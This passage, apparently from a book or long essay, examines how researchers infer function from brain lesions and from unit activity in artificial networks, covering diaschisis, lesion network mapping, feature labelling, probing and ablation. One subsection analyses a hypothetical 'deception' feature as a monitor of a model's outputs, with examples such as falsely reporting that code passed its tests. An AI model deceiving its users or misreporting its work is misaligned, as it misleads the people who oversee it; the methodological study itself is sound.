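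The problems caused by connections and by correlated damage need different remedies. A lesion that destroyed exactly one region would cause no collateral damage, but its effects could still spread through that region's connections.

### Loss of activity in healthy tissue

In 1914, the neurologist Constantin von Monakow introduced the term diaschisis for a loss of activity in an intact region caused by damage to a connected region. He used it to explain why patients often improve in the weeks after a stroke, although dead tissue doesn't grow back. On his account, part of the early deficit came from healthy regions that had temporarily stopped working.

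Brain scans later showed the effect. In 1980, Jean-Claude Baron and colleagues reported that a stroke in one half of the cerebrum can reduce blood flow and oxygen use in the opposite half of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. The stroke doesn't damage the cerebellum directly, but the cerebellum normally receives a lot of input from the cortex on the other side.

Diaschisis can also depend on what the patient is doing. In *Dynamic Diaschisis*, Price, Warburton and colleagues (2001) scanned four patients with damage to Broca's area while they looked at words and strings of consonants. In healthy people, words increase activity in part of the left inferior temporal cortex. That region was intact in all four patients, but words decreased its activity. Another intact region, in the middle of the temporal lobe, responded normally. Price and colleagues proposed that the inferior temporal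 region depends on signals from the frontal lobe when people see words.

If damage to Broca's area makes the temporal cortex respond abnormally, and a task fails because of that response, a researcher who infers function from the damage would credit Broca's area with an operation that the temporal cortex performs. The failure shows only that the damage disrupted something the task needs, either in the damaged region or in a region that depends on it.

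### The Sprague effect

In diaschisis, damage to one region lowers activity in another. But some connections are inhibitory: activity in one region suppresses activity in another, so removing two regions can do less harm than removing one.

In 1966, the neuroscientist James Sprague removed the visual areas of the cortex on the right side of cats' brains, and the cats stopped responding to anything in the left half of their visual field. He then removed the left superior colliculus, one of a pair of midbrain structures that help to turn the eyes and head towards objects. The cats began turning towards objects on their left again.

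The second operation showed that a cat can turn towards objects on its left without the right visual cortex, although the first operation alone would have suggested that this cortex detects those objects and is needed for the turn. Sprague proposed that the cortex excites the colliculus on its own side, while the two colliculi inhibit each other. Without excitation from the cortex, the right colliculus couldn't overcome inhibition from the left. Removing the left colliculus ended the inhibition, and so did cutting the bundle of fibres that joins the two colliculi.

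Part of that explanation was wrong. In 1989, Wallace, Rosenquist and Sprague concluded that the important fibres in the bundle did not come from the opposite colliculus. A year later they restored orienting by destroying cells in the substantia nigra, another midbrain structure, which sends inhibitory fibres across the midline. The original operation had probably worked because it cut fibres that were only passing through. Sprague had inferred what the left colliculus does from the effect of removing it, and that inference failed for much the same reason as the one about the cortex.

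Something similar can happen in people. In 1996, Patrik Vuilleumier and colleagues described a patient who ignored things on the left after a stroke in the right parietal lobe. The problem disappeared abruptly after another stroke, in the left frontal lobe. This is only one patient, but gradual recovery would not easily explain the sudden change.

### A three-part example

Suppose a system has three parts, A, B and C. A always has activity 1. C also has activity 1, and it controls B, whose activity is 1 − C. The output is A − B, and the behaviour occurs if the output is at least 1.

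In the intact system, C keeps B at 0, so the output is 1. Removing C lets B rise to 1, which reduces the output to 0 and stops the behaviour. Removing B as well brings the output back to 1. A produces the output, and C only keeps B from suppressing it.

If a behaviour fails when either A or C is removed but continues without B, A and C appear equally important and B appears to do nothing. Removing B and C together can show that A produces the behaviour without C, which removing the parts one at a time would not reveal.

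Even that result fits more than one design. In a system closer to Sprague's own explanation, B is always active, and C adds to the output directly. The table compares the two designs.

| Parts removed | C silences B: output = A − B, B = 1 − C | C adds to the output: output = A + C − B, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 |

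If the experimenter sees only whether the behaviour occurs, the designs differ only in the last row. With A and B gone, C can produce the behaviour only in the design on the right. Recording from B would also distinguish the designs, because B is active in only one of the intact systems.

### Simulated lesions in a connected brain

To investigate how often such mistakes might arise in a realistic network, Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On Imputing Function to Structure from the Behavioural Effects of Lesions*, simulated the connections among areas of the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex. They removed parts of the network and calculated how much activity fell elsewhere. Every conventional method of inferring function from lesions, including double dissociation, readily led them to assign functions to the wrong structures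 when they applied it to the results.

A double dissociation could lead researchers to the wrong regions. Suppose region P performs an operation that only task 1 needs, and region Q performs one that only task 2 needs. P can't work without input from region X, and Q can't work without input from region Y. Damage to X then impairs only task 1, and damage to Y impairs only task 2. This is a perfect double dissociation, even though P and Q, the regions that perform the two operations, are intact.

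The simulation depends on assumptions about how activity spreads, so it can't tell us what proportion of published claims about real brains are wrong.

Young and colleagues proposed a more formal method of inferring function from lesions, in which knowing the connections is necessary but insufficient. A researcher who doesn't know that C connects to B has no reason to suspect that losing C changes B. But a wiring diagram doesn't show whether C excites or silences B, or what either of them computes. When they applied their method to a small network that reproduced the Sprague effect, they could work out from lesions which structures contributed to orienting. However, they had a complete model of that network, which nobody has for a brain.

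### Sudden silencing and permanent loss

Researchers can also silence a region for minutes or hours with a drug or with light, then let it recover. *Acute Off-Target Effects of Neural Circuit Manipulations* (Otchy et al., 2015) found that this can be more misleading than a permanent lesion, even though it gives the brain no time to reorganise, which seems like an advantage.

Otchy and colleagues worked with songbirds, which learn a courtship song and then repeat it very precisely. A brain region called Nif sends signals to another called HVC, which helps to control the song. When the researchers suddenly silenced Nif, the song was severely disrupted at once. But when they destroyed Nif permanently, the birds recovered their songs within days. The researchers found the same conflict in rats that had learned a precise pattern of movements. Temporarily silencing the motor cortex severely disrupted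 the pattern, although rats recover such skills after permanent damage to the same area.

Recordings from HVC in the songbirds explained the difference. Losing Nif caused a temporary disturbance of activity in HVC, a form of diaschisis, and that activity returned to normal over the same days as the song. Otchy and colleagues suggested that neurons in HVC had adjusted to the loss of input and restored their usual level of activity.

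The sudden silencing shows that Nif is causally relevant to the song in a normal bird, since HVC needs input from Nif, or at least is disrupted by losing it abruptly. It doesn't show that Nif contains the instructions for the song. The recovery after permanent damage shows that the rest of the brain can produce the learned song without Nif. Another region might have taken over Nif's role, but the quick recovery, in step with HVC, makes it more likely that the instructions were elsewhere from the start.

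This complicates the evidence from the patient who couldn't read while clinicians stimulated the left occipito-temporal cortex. The stimulation may also have disturbed a second, connected reading system that might otherwise have been enough for the patient to read.

### Damage that follows the arteries

Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery. Arteries divide into smaller and smaller branches, so a blockage near the base of one can cut off blood to all the tissue its branches supply, while a blockage further along affects only part of that tissue. Neighbouring pieces of tissue therefore often die together, and some combinations of damage are much more common than others.

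To find the cause of a deficit, researchers usually collect scans from many patients, divide the brain into voxels and test each voxel separately. If patients with damage to a voxel have the deficit much more often than patients without that damage, researchers count the voxel as important. This method, called mass-univariate lesion mapping, does not account for the possibility that damage to one voxel may usually come with damage to another.

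Suppose damage to either half of area A causes a deficit, and area B plays no part in it. B lies near the base of the artery that supplies both areas, so every stroke that damages A also destroys B.

| Damaged tissue | Patients | Deficit |
|---|---|---|
| Front half of A, and B | 20 | Yes |
| Back half of A, and B | 20 | Yes |
| B only | 10 | No |
| Neither A nor B | 60 | No |

Of the 50 patients with damage to B, 40 have the deficit, and none of the other 60 do. All 20 patients with damage to the front half of A have the deficit, but so do 20 of the 90 whose front half is intact, because they lost the back half. Damage to B therefore correlates more strongly with the deficit (0.83) than damage to either half of A does (0.62), so the standard method would identify B as the most important area.

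An analysis of all the tissue together could do better, because the rule "damage to either half of A" fits every patient, while "damage to B" misclassifies the ten patients with damage to B alone. Without those ten, both rules would fit perfectly, and no statistical method could distinguish between them.

Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured how large such errors are in practice. They took real lesions from scans of 581 stroke patients from University College London Hospitals and combined them with invented deficits, because researchers know which tissue a real deficit depends on only from lesion mapping, the method being tested. For each of 90,469 voxels, they labelled every patient whose stroke included that voxel as impaired, ran the standard analysis and recorded where it placed the cause.

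The centre of the inferred region was on average 15.7 mm from the true voxel, far enough to place a function in a different area or even a different lobe. The errors followed the arteries, whereas random collateral damage would have produced errors with no consistent direction. Locations in the cortex tended to shift towards the deep white matter, and many shifted towards the path of the middle cerebral artery.

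The figure of 15.7 mm refers only to the centre of each region. In these simulations, the whole region always included the true voxel, so a researcher who reported all of it would have been imprecise but not wrong. This is not guaranteed when a deficit depends on a larger area. Mah and colleagues also tested Brodmann areas, which are standard divisions of the cortex, assuming that destroying at least 20% of an area would cause a deficit nine times out of ten. The average error was 15.9 mm, or 15.2 mm when they used the most significant voxel instead of the centre.

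Patients with visuospatial neglect ignore one side of the space around them. Some evidence links neglect to Brodmann areas 39 and 44, in the parietal and frontal lobes, but another lesion study linked it to the superior temporal gyrus, in the temporal lobe. Mah and colleagues also simulated a deficit that followed damage to either area 39 or area 44, and the standard analysis placed it mainly around the superior temporal gyrus. The temporal result therefore can't rule out areas 39 and 44 as the cause of neglect, though the simulation doesn't establish that they are.

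A larger sample or a replication by another team wouldn't remove the error, because the arteries bias every sample in the same way. Researchers also can't shift each result back by the average error, because the size and direction of the error depend on how many areas the function needs and where those areas are, which is what the researchers are trying to find out.

### Analysing all the damage together

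Mah and colleagues recommended multivariate methods, which use the pattern of damage across the whole brain. They trained a classifier to predict the simulated deficit from all 90,469 voxels together. When the deficit depended on areas 39 and 44, the classifier detected 80% of the impaired patients and correctly classified 97% of the others as unimpaired, and the voxels with the largest weights were in those two areas. The results were less clear for a deficit that depended on areas 37 and 38, but still much better than those from the standard analysis.

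Two successful examples don't show that the weights are generally reliable, and Weiskopf's objection to reading function from a classifier's weights also applies here. Mah and colleagues warned that the approach might fail when a deficit depends on more areas, and that it needs hundreds or thousands of patients.

Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024), in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, tested more cases with the same 581 patients. They divided the cortex into 41 Brodmann areas, decided which areas a made-up function depended on and checked whether four methods could find them. Two methods considered one area at a time, one by correlating the amount of damage with performance and the other by comparing patients with and without damage. The two multivariate methods were a prediction method, which measures how much predictions worsen when an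 area is left out of the data, and a method based on Shapley values. The table gives the percentage of areas each method classified correctly.

| What the function depends on | Correlation | Group comparison | Prediction | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One area, all or nothing | 33% | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| One area, in proportion to intact tissue | 29% | 46% | 96% | 95% |
| Area 39 or area 44, either being enough | 22% | 34% | 100% | 100% |
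| Average of intact tissue in areas 39 and 44 | 22% | 29% | 26% | 33% |

When a function depended on one area, all four methods always found it. The low scores came from false alarms. In the all-or-nothing case, the correlation method also implicated about 28 of the 40 irrelevant areas. Adjusting for the total size of each patient's lesion raised the accuracy of the group comparison from 48% to 71%, but many false alarms remained.

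The multivariate methods score poorly in the last row because the score counts any contribution from an irrelevant area as an error, however small. Irrelevant areas received 10% of the total contribution with the prediction method and 20% with the Shapley method, compared with about 90% for the two simpler methods. A researcher who looked only at the largest contributions would therefore do much better with a multivariate method.

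The comparison is also less decisive because Zavaglia and colleagues trained each multivariate method in two or three ways and kept the most accurate version. This is impossible with real patients because nobody knows the right answer. The methods also did worse on noisy data than their accuracy scores suggest. In one test, pairs of areas could each support a function, and the researchers made 10% of the scores unreliable. The prediction method then assigned 95% of the contribution to irrelevant areas, up from 1%, although its accuracy score was 100%. For the Shapley method, the share rose from 12% to 23%.

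Earlier comparisons had also disagreed. Zavaglia and colleagues cite one that found a multivariate method systematically more accurate, one that found no clear advantage, and one in which a multivariate method still shifted results along the arteries. *Methodological choices strongly modulate the sensitivity and specificity of lesion-symptom mapping analyses*, which used scans from 959 stroke survivors, found that multivariate methods produced regions that matched the true ones more closely overall, but simpler methods missed the true regions less often. Multivariate methods are probably better for avoiding false locations, if the sample includes enough patients whose damage didn't follow the usual pattern.

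### Lesion network mapping

Lesion network mapping is meant to explain, using the brain's connections, why damage in different places can cause the same symptom. If the damaged places all connect to one network, disrupting that network might cause the symptom. Aaron Boes, Michael Fox and colleagues developed the method in 2015. According to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, more than 200 studies and at least seven clinical trials have relied on it, including trials that use the maps to decide where to stimulate patients' brains.

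Researchers usually estimate each lesion's connections from a standard set of scans of about 1,000 healthy people at rest, rather than measuring the patients' own connections. They calculate how strongly activity at the lesion's location correlates, in those scans, with activity in every other part of the brain, which gives one connectivity map per lesion. Then they combine the maps from all the patients with a symptom and look for regions that most of the lesions connect to.

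Martijn van den Heuvel noticed in December 2024 that the published map for psychosis looked very like those for addiction and depression. van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, a paper in *Nature Neuroscience*, traced the similarity to the method itself. If C is the standard table of connections, with one row for each brain region, and M is a table showing which regions each patient has lost, then the map is

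map = Σ(M × C),

where the sum runs over patients. In other words, the method selects the rows of C that match the lesions and adds them up. With lesions scattered over the whole brain, it selects something close to every row. The result is then close to the sum of all the rows, which shows how strongly each region connects to the rest of the brain and has nothing to do with any disorder.

A brain with four regions, W, X, Y and Z, is enough to show the problem. X is a hub with strong connections to the others. The table leaves out each region's connection with itself.

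| Lesions | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | – | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Y | 0.1 | 0.5 | – | 0.1 |
| Z | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | – |
| Disorder 1: W and Y | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Disorder 2: W and Z | 0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Disorder 3: Y and Z | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

X dominates the maps of all three disorders, even though they involve different lesions, none of which is in X. It would dominate the maps whatever symptoms the patients had.

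Real maps show the same tendency. In simulations with 20 to 25 scattered lesions, a typical number for these studies, the maps correlated with the sum of all the rows at more than 0.62. One published map, for patients who feel that they don't control their own actions, had a typical correlation of 0.84 with maps from random lesions. The most common regions in published maps, including the insula, appeared in up to 74% of them.

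van den Heuvel and colleagues also compared 102 published maps with one another and found an average correlation of 0.40, ignoring whether each correlation was positive or negative. This is higher than one would expect for unrelated conditions, but it means that a typical pair of maps shares only about 16% of its variance. "Nearly identical" describes some pairs much better than others.

Van den Heuvel and colleagues accept that many disorders might really involve the same hubs, but the maps can't be evidence of this if mapping random lesions produces the same hubs.

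### The reply from users of the method

Shan Siddiqi, a psychiatrist who has co-authored more than 30 papers that use lesion network mapping, reanalysed his data with Fox and posted the results in February 2026 as *The methodological foundations of lesion network mapping remain sound*. *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026) reports that they tested whether real maps are specific to a condition, as the method's users believe, or similar across conditions for mathematical reasons. Siddiqi concluded that the maps were specific and that the critics had misunderstood how researchers use the method.

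His main argument concerns specificity testing, in which researchers compare lesions that cause one symptom with lesions that cause others. Both sets produce the hub pattern, so the comparison should cancel it out and leave only what distinguishes the symptom. Siddiqi said that van den Heuvel's team had not done this. Fox conceded that users of the method had never published clear instructions for it, and that readers could easily miss how important these tests are.

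Specificity testing answers the charge that a map shows only hubs, but in the critics' simulations the tests were too easy to pass. The critics generated about 500,000 artificial lesions that caused no symptom, grouped them into sets and measured how much the lesions in each set overlapped, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical lesions). At an overlap of only 0.16, 64% of the sets passed the usual tests, and above 0.25 nearly all did. A set can therefore pass just because its lesions are close together, as strokes in the same artery's territory often are.

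František Váša of King's College London, who was not involved in the critique, thought the truth lay somewhere in between, because van den Heuvel's team had not conclusively shown that the maps contain no information about specific conditions. As of April 2026, Siddiqi and Fox were still waiting for a formal response from the team.

### Comparing maps with random lesions

Several researchers have proposed null models, which show what lesion network mapping would produce if the positions of the lesions were unrelated to the symptom. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, moved each lesion to random places in the brain 10,000 times while preserving its size and shape and the overall overlap between lesions. They kept a region in the map only if the real lesions connected to it more consistently than the random ones did,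 so a hub needed more consistent connections than other regions to be kept.

Maps for visual deficits, amnesia and stuttering passed this test in some regions. The visual map included the visual cortex, and the amnesia map included the hippocampus. No region passed for migraine, for 100 lesions taken from a mixture of disorders or for 100 artificial lesions. The last two should fail, so their failure is reassuring. The migraine result is harder to interpret because the analysis used only 11 locations, which may have been too few to detect a real network.

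van den Heuvel and colleagues had tried null models too, with much worse results. Of the 78 maps for which they had lesion data, 70 did not differ significantly from maps of random lesions, even by a lenient standard. They also objected in principle that random lesions always produce similar, hub-dominated maps, so they don't provide a meaningful range of alternatives. The objection in principle seems weak, because a null model is supposed to show what the method produces when there is nothing to find. The 70 failures are more troubling. Cui and colleagues took their amnesia and stuttering lesions from the critics' own collection, so the conflict probably has more to do with how each team built its null model than with the patients.

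Passing such a test may also be weaker evidence than it seems. Visual deficits often come from damage to the visual system, whose regions connect strongly to one another. Lesions there will produce a map of the visual system and easily beat randomly placed lesions, but a simple map of the lesion locations might have shown the same thing. The layout of the arteries also makes strokes more common in some places than others, whatever the symptoms, so real lesions could beat random ones for that reason alone. Lesions from stroke patients without the symptom would be a better comparison.

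Cui and colleagues also compared related conditions by removing what their maps share. They tested this on published brain scans from three kinds of working-memory task, which used words, faces and locations. The original maps correlated with one another at 0.71 to 0.80, and the final maps barely overlapped. That drop is partly a result of the method, since subtracting what maps have in common makes them less alike. The final maps' matches with the NeuroSynth terms "word", "face" and "spatial" are more informative, although the correlations were only 0.33, 0.19 and 0.13.

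*Heterogeneous Negative Gray Matter Volume Deviations Converge on a Shared Depression Circuit* applies a similar null model to people with depression and makes a suitably limited claim. Its researchers randomised the locations of each patient's grey matter loss but kept the same standard connections. They interpret the surviving regions as places where the patients' maps converge more than they would if the locations were random. They do not interpret them as evidence that the convergence is independent of the standard connections.

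None of these tests shows that a lesion disrupted the network on the map. The method assumes something like diaschisis in regions connected to the lesion, but it infers those connections from data on healthy people and doesn't measure activity in the patients. A correlation between two healthy regions also doesn't show which one influences the other, or whether either would stop working if the other died. Researchers can check the maps by using them to predict which deficits new patients will have. Askham reports that a 2020 study of stroke patients found the maps could not predict this, while Boes told The Transmitter that in his laboratory they often improve predictions.

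## Reading a network's function from what activates its units

Researchers who study artificial networks can record every unit exactly, on any input they choose. This removes many sources of error that affect brain studies, but it doesn't justify inferring a unit's function from its activity. Researchers still have to decide what the activity means, usually by looking at the inputs that activate the unit most.

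### How a feature gets its label

To label a unit or feature, a researcher runs the network on a large collection of texts, records how active the unit or feature is at each word, and ranks the texts by the highest activity in each. The researcher then reads the top-ranked texts and names what they have in common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes studies from 2015 and 2016 in which researchers inspected units by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. A sparse autoencoder can produce millions of features, too many to inspect by hand, so researchers often have a language model read the top texts and suggest a label.

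The top of the ranking can make a label look much better than it is. Suppose a collection holds a million texts, 50,000 of them in French, and a feature is active on 10,000. The 20 texts that activate it most are all French, so the researcher labels it "French". The full counts might look like this:

| | French | Not French |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Feature not active | 47,000 | 943,000 |

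The feature is active on only 6% of French texts, and only 30% of the texts that activate it are French. Neither figure can be inferred from just the 20 texts that activate it most strongly.

The 6% is the feature's hit rate. The 30% is how often the concept is present when the feature is active, which is the figure a reverse inference needs. The texts that activate the feature most are evidence only about the 30%, and only for the feature's strongest activity.

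Even if researchers checked every text in a collection, the second percentage would apply only to that collection. If half the texts were French, 89% of those that activated the feature would be French, even with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate. Researchers can measure both rates by sampling texts at every level of activity, including texts that contain the concept but don't activate the feature.

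Researchers can also start from a concept. They collect one set of texts that contain it and another that don't, and take the difference between the network's average activity on the two sets as the direction for that concept. This practically guarantees that the direction is more active on texts like the first set, but other things may activate it too.

### A deception feature and its false alarms

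Suppose a feature labelled "deception" is active on 95% of a model's deceptive outputs and 1% of its honest ones, and that one output in 1,000 is deceptive. In 100,000 outputs, we would expect these counts:

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Feature not active | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 outputs that activate the feature, about 9%, are deceptive. The Bayes factor is 95, far higher than the 2.3 for Broca's area and language, but deception is so rare overall that it remains unlikely even when the feature is active.

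A test on equal numbers of deceptive and honest outputs would hide the problem, because 99% of the outputs that activated the feature would be deceptive. In ordinary use, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1% for even half of the outputs that activated the feature to be deceptive.

The feature could still help people decide which outputs to check. A reviewer who read the 1,094 flagged outputs would find 95 of the 100 deceptive ones without reading the other 98,906. But a flag alone isn't enough to conclude that an output is deceptive, since 999 of the flagged outputs are not.

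The calculation also assumes that the feature responds to deceiving, when it may respond to deception as a topic. The two come apart in ordinary outputs:

| | Discusses deception | Doesn't discuss deception |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | A false denial of having lied | A false report that some code passed its tests |
| Honest | Advice on spotting a fraudulent email | A recipe for soup |

A feature for the act would be active on the top row, and a feature for the topic on the left column. Researchers who tested the feature only on false denials and soup recipes couldn't tell which they had.

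Suppose the researchers obtained their deceptive outputs by asking the model to play a con artist, and 95% of those outputs discussed deception. A feature that responds only to the topic of deception could then achieve the 95% hit rate. In ordinary use, the model might lie mostly about whether its code works, and the feature might be active on 1% of those lies, the same rate as for honest outputs. The Bayes factor would then fall from 95 to 1, so the feature's activity would be no evidence of deception.

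### Information that a network encodes and information that it uses

A feature may track exactly what its label says and still play no part in the network's behaviour. For example, suppose we add a third hidden unit to either of the exclusive-or networks. The unit copies input A, but its connection to the output has a weight of zero. A probe can read A perfectly from this unit, yet the unit has no effect on the network's output.

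Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues (2021) found that language models encode linguistic properties even when the task they were trained on doesn't require them, a result cited in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Probes can detect such a property because the input words carry it and nothing in training forces the network to discard it. Similarly, a study of human vision found that researchers could decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object.

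Researchers can test whether a network uses a property by removing it from the activity. Suppose a probe reads the property along a direction v of length 1. If h is the network's activity, written as a list of numbers, then the activity without that direction is

h′ = h − (h · v)v,

where h · v measures how far h extends along v. Since h′ · v is always zero, that probe now gives the same answer for every input. The property may remain readable along other directions, so a researcher may have to train a new probe and repeat the step several times. If the network's behaviour doesn't change once no such probe works, the network probably wasn't using the property in any form that the probes could read.

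Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021) named this approach amnesic probing. According to Hu and colleagues, Elazar's team found that a probe's accuracy in detecting a property doesn't necessarily reflect how much that property affects the model's behaviour. The model may therefore make no use of a property that a probe detects accurately, and rely on one that a probe detects less accurately.

When behaviour does change, the result is harder to interpret, because removing one property can remove others that tend to occur with it. If plural subjects mostly appear in long sentences, erasing information about whether the subject is plural may also erase some information about sentence length. Researchers therefore need to check that the damage to behaviour occurs where the label predicts.

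*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) uses ablation to test labels inferred from activity in a language model whose units compute explicit logical operations. One unit distinguished function words, such as "the" and "of", from content words. Ablating that unit alone hardly changed the model's predictions. Removing the direction that separates the two kinds of word from the layer's whole output did 148 times as much harm as removing a random direction. As the label predicts, the harm was greater at function words, but only by a factor of 1.6. For a feature that marked sentence boundaries, removing the direction did 228 times as much harm as removing a random one, and the harm was greater at the boundaries by a factor of 4.2.

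The paper attributes the difference to redundancy. Training had spread the distinction over many units, so the model did not need this one. The unit's activity was still good evidence that the model was using the distinction at that point in the text.

### Selective units and important units

It is tempting to assume that the units with the clearest labels matter most. In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues tested this in networks that classify images. A common index of a unit's selectivity is

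selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r),

where m is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most and r is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. Morcos and colleagues ablated units and found that their selectivity didn't predict how much they contributed to the network's accuracy on new images.

Later experiments found that some selective units do affect how a network performs. Hu and colleagues cite David Bau and colleagues (2020), who identified units that responded to recognisable concepts and changed the network's behaviour by manipulating them. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) describes a study by Bolei Zhou and colleagues in which a small number of units largely determined a network's accuracy on particular classes.

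These findings are compatible, partly because the studies measured different things. Suppose a network recognises ten equally common classes, each with 90% accuracy, and removing a "cat" unit reduces only its accuracy on cats, to 40%. Its overall accuracy then falls from 90% to just 85%. A researcher who measures overall accuracy may decide that the unit hardly matters, while one who measures accuracy on each class will see that the network needs it for cats. A less selective unit that helps slightly with every class could have a larger effect on overall accuracy.

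More recent work on much larger models has also found that activity is an unreliable guide to importance. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find specialised regions in individual brains. An earlier study had used it on language models to find units whose ablation seriously impaired performance on language tasks. Jamaa and colleagues applied it to theory of mind and mathematics in 11 language models and five models that also process images.

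To find theory-of-mind units, they compared activity on ten stories about someone's false belief with activity on ten stories about an out-of-date photograph. Both kinds of story involve a misleading representation, but only the first requires reasoning about a mind. To find mathematics units, they compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. They then set the most active 1% of units to zero and measured how much accuracy fell on separate tests. As controls, they did the same to the least active 1% and to randomly chosen units.

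Ablating the most active units did not do significantly more harm than the controls on any of the tests. On one mathematics test, ablating the least active units did significantly more harm. The units' labels also didn't predict which units mattered more for theory of mind. Ablating the units found with arithmetic reduced accuracy on all three theory-of-mind tests by more than ablating the units found with stories about beliefs.

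The experiment shows that a contrast which seems to isolate a mental process can select units with no special importance for it. It doesn't show that the models lack specialised units, because twenty stories may be too few to find them, and Jamaa and colleagues examined only the output of each layer. Activity there can also be negative, so if the "least active" units included strongly negative ones, setting them to zero would have been a large change.

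A unit's activity is a partial guide to how much the network relies on it. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) found a correlation of 0.66 between the two, which leaves more than half of the variation in reliance unexplained. The network relied little on many highly active units.

Choosing units that have close counterparts in a separately trained model can work better, and it doesn't require knowing what the units represent. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) studied these "Rosetta neurons". Ablating all 2,672 of them in one small language model, about 7% of its units of that type, made its predictions much worse. Ablating the same number of other neurons from the same layers did less harm. This criterion may pick out important units because two models are unlikely to develop the same unit by accident.

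Complete selectivity for one concept also seems to be rare. Neuroscientists use the term "grandmother cell" for a hypothetical neuron that responds to only one thing, such as a person's grandmother. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, looked for something similar in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it hospital records and used diagnoses as the concepts.

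For each unit and diagnosis, they calculated p, the fraction of all units that carried at least as much information about the diagnosis as that unit did. They called −log p the unit's surprisal, which is high when few other units are as informative. A unit's selectivity for a diagnosis was its surprisal for that diagnosis divided by its total surprisal across all diagnoses, so a perfect grandmother cell would score 1.

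The highest score was 0.73, for a unit associated with congenital malformations, and most units were not selective at all. In two of the four prediction tasks, even the best unit's score was not statistically significant. Knauer and Rodner point out that the score covers only the concepts they tested and tends to be higher when they test fewer concepts. A unit that looks selective among 20 diagnoses may respond just as strongly to something no diagnosis describes.

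### Why simple features dominate the activity

Researchers often look first at whatever explains most of the variance in a network's activity, which can make them miss computations that matter just as much. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple network that learned to report two independent features of its input. One was easy to compute from a weighted sum of the inputs, and the other required a much more complicated rule. The network reported both perfectly on new data, yet in the last hidden layer the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance in activity and the hard one only about 5%.

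For example, suppose a single unit's activity is 3E + H, where E is 1 if the easy feature is present and 0 otherwise, and H is defined the same way for the hard feature.

| Easy feature (E) | Hard feature (H) | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 |

If all four cases are equally common, the easy feature accounts for 90% of the variance. A researcher who counts the unit as active above 2 will find it active exactly when the easy feature is present, and will label it as a detector of that feature. But the unit encodes both features perfectly, since an activity of 1 or 4 means the hard feature is present. Lampinen and colleagues found a similar pattern in their network, where even units that encoded the hard feature tended to respond more strongly to the easy one.

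They say the imbalance arises mainly because networks usually learn simple features first, and whatever a network learns first tends to take up more of its activity. When they trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close.

The second reason is that there are more ways to compute a complicated feature than a simple one. The hidden units of the two exclusive-or networks, for example, divide up the four possible inputs differently. A large network can use several such methods at once, which spreads the feature over many directions, each with only a little of the variance.

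The imbalance also distorts comparisons between networks. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks by checking whether the same pairs of inputs produced similar activity in each. By this measure, a network trained on both features was very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard feature weren't very similar to one another, although they all computed the same thing. Neuroscientists use the same kind of comparison to judge whether an artificial network works like a brain, so a close match may show only that both represent the same simple features.

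Lampinen and colleagues use the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Someone who recorded the computer's activity without the key would see what looked like noise, even though the computer was doing useful arithmetic.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. In a standard analysis of the time, activity in some voxels was significantly related to the task. The analysis tested a great many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. If a scan covers 60,000 voxels and each has a one in 1,000 chance of passing the test by accident, about 60 will pass even when there is no brain activity.

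*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on artificial networks has a similar problem. The closest equivalent of a dead salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The paper cites studies in which several popular methods produced plausible explanations of such networks. Sparse autoencoders, for example, found features that seemed to have clear meanings. A convincing list of top-activating texts therefore doesn't show that the network has learned the concept named in the label.

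As a demonstration, the researchers ran film reviews through a randomised version of BERT, an early transformer language model. They found "significant" correlations between its activity and whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. The correlations would probably disappear after a correction for multiple tests, as the salmon's did. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because a random network's activity still carries information about its input. Reviews containing "awful" produce different activity from reviews containing "wonderful" even if the weights are random, and a probe can learn to tell them apart.

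The paper separates four ways in which an explanation can fail. The examples in this table apply them to a probe for deception:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance or on arbitrary choices | The probe finds a different direction when trained on another sample |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | No single direction predicts deception well |
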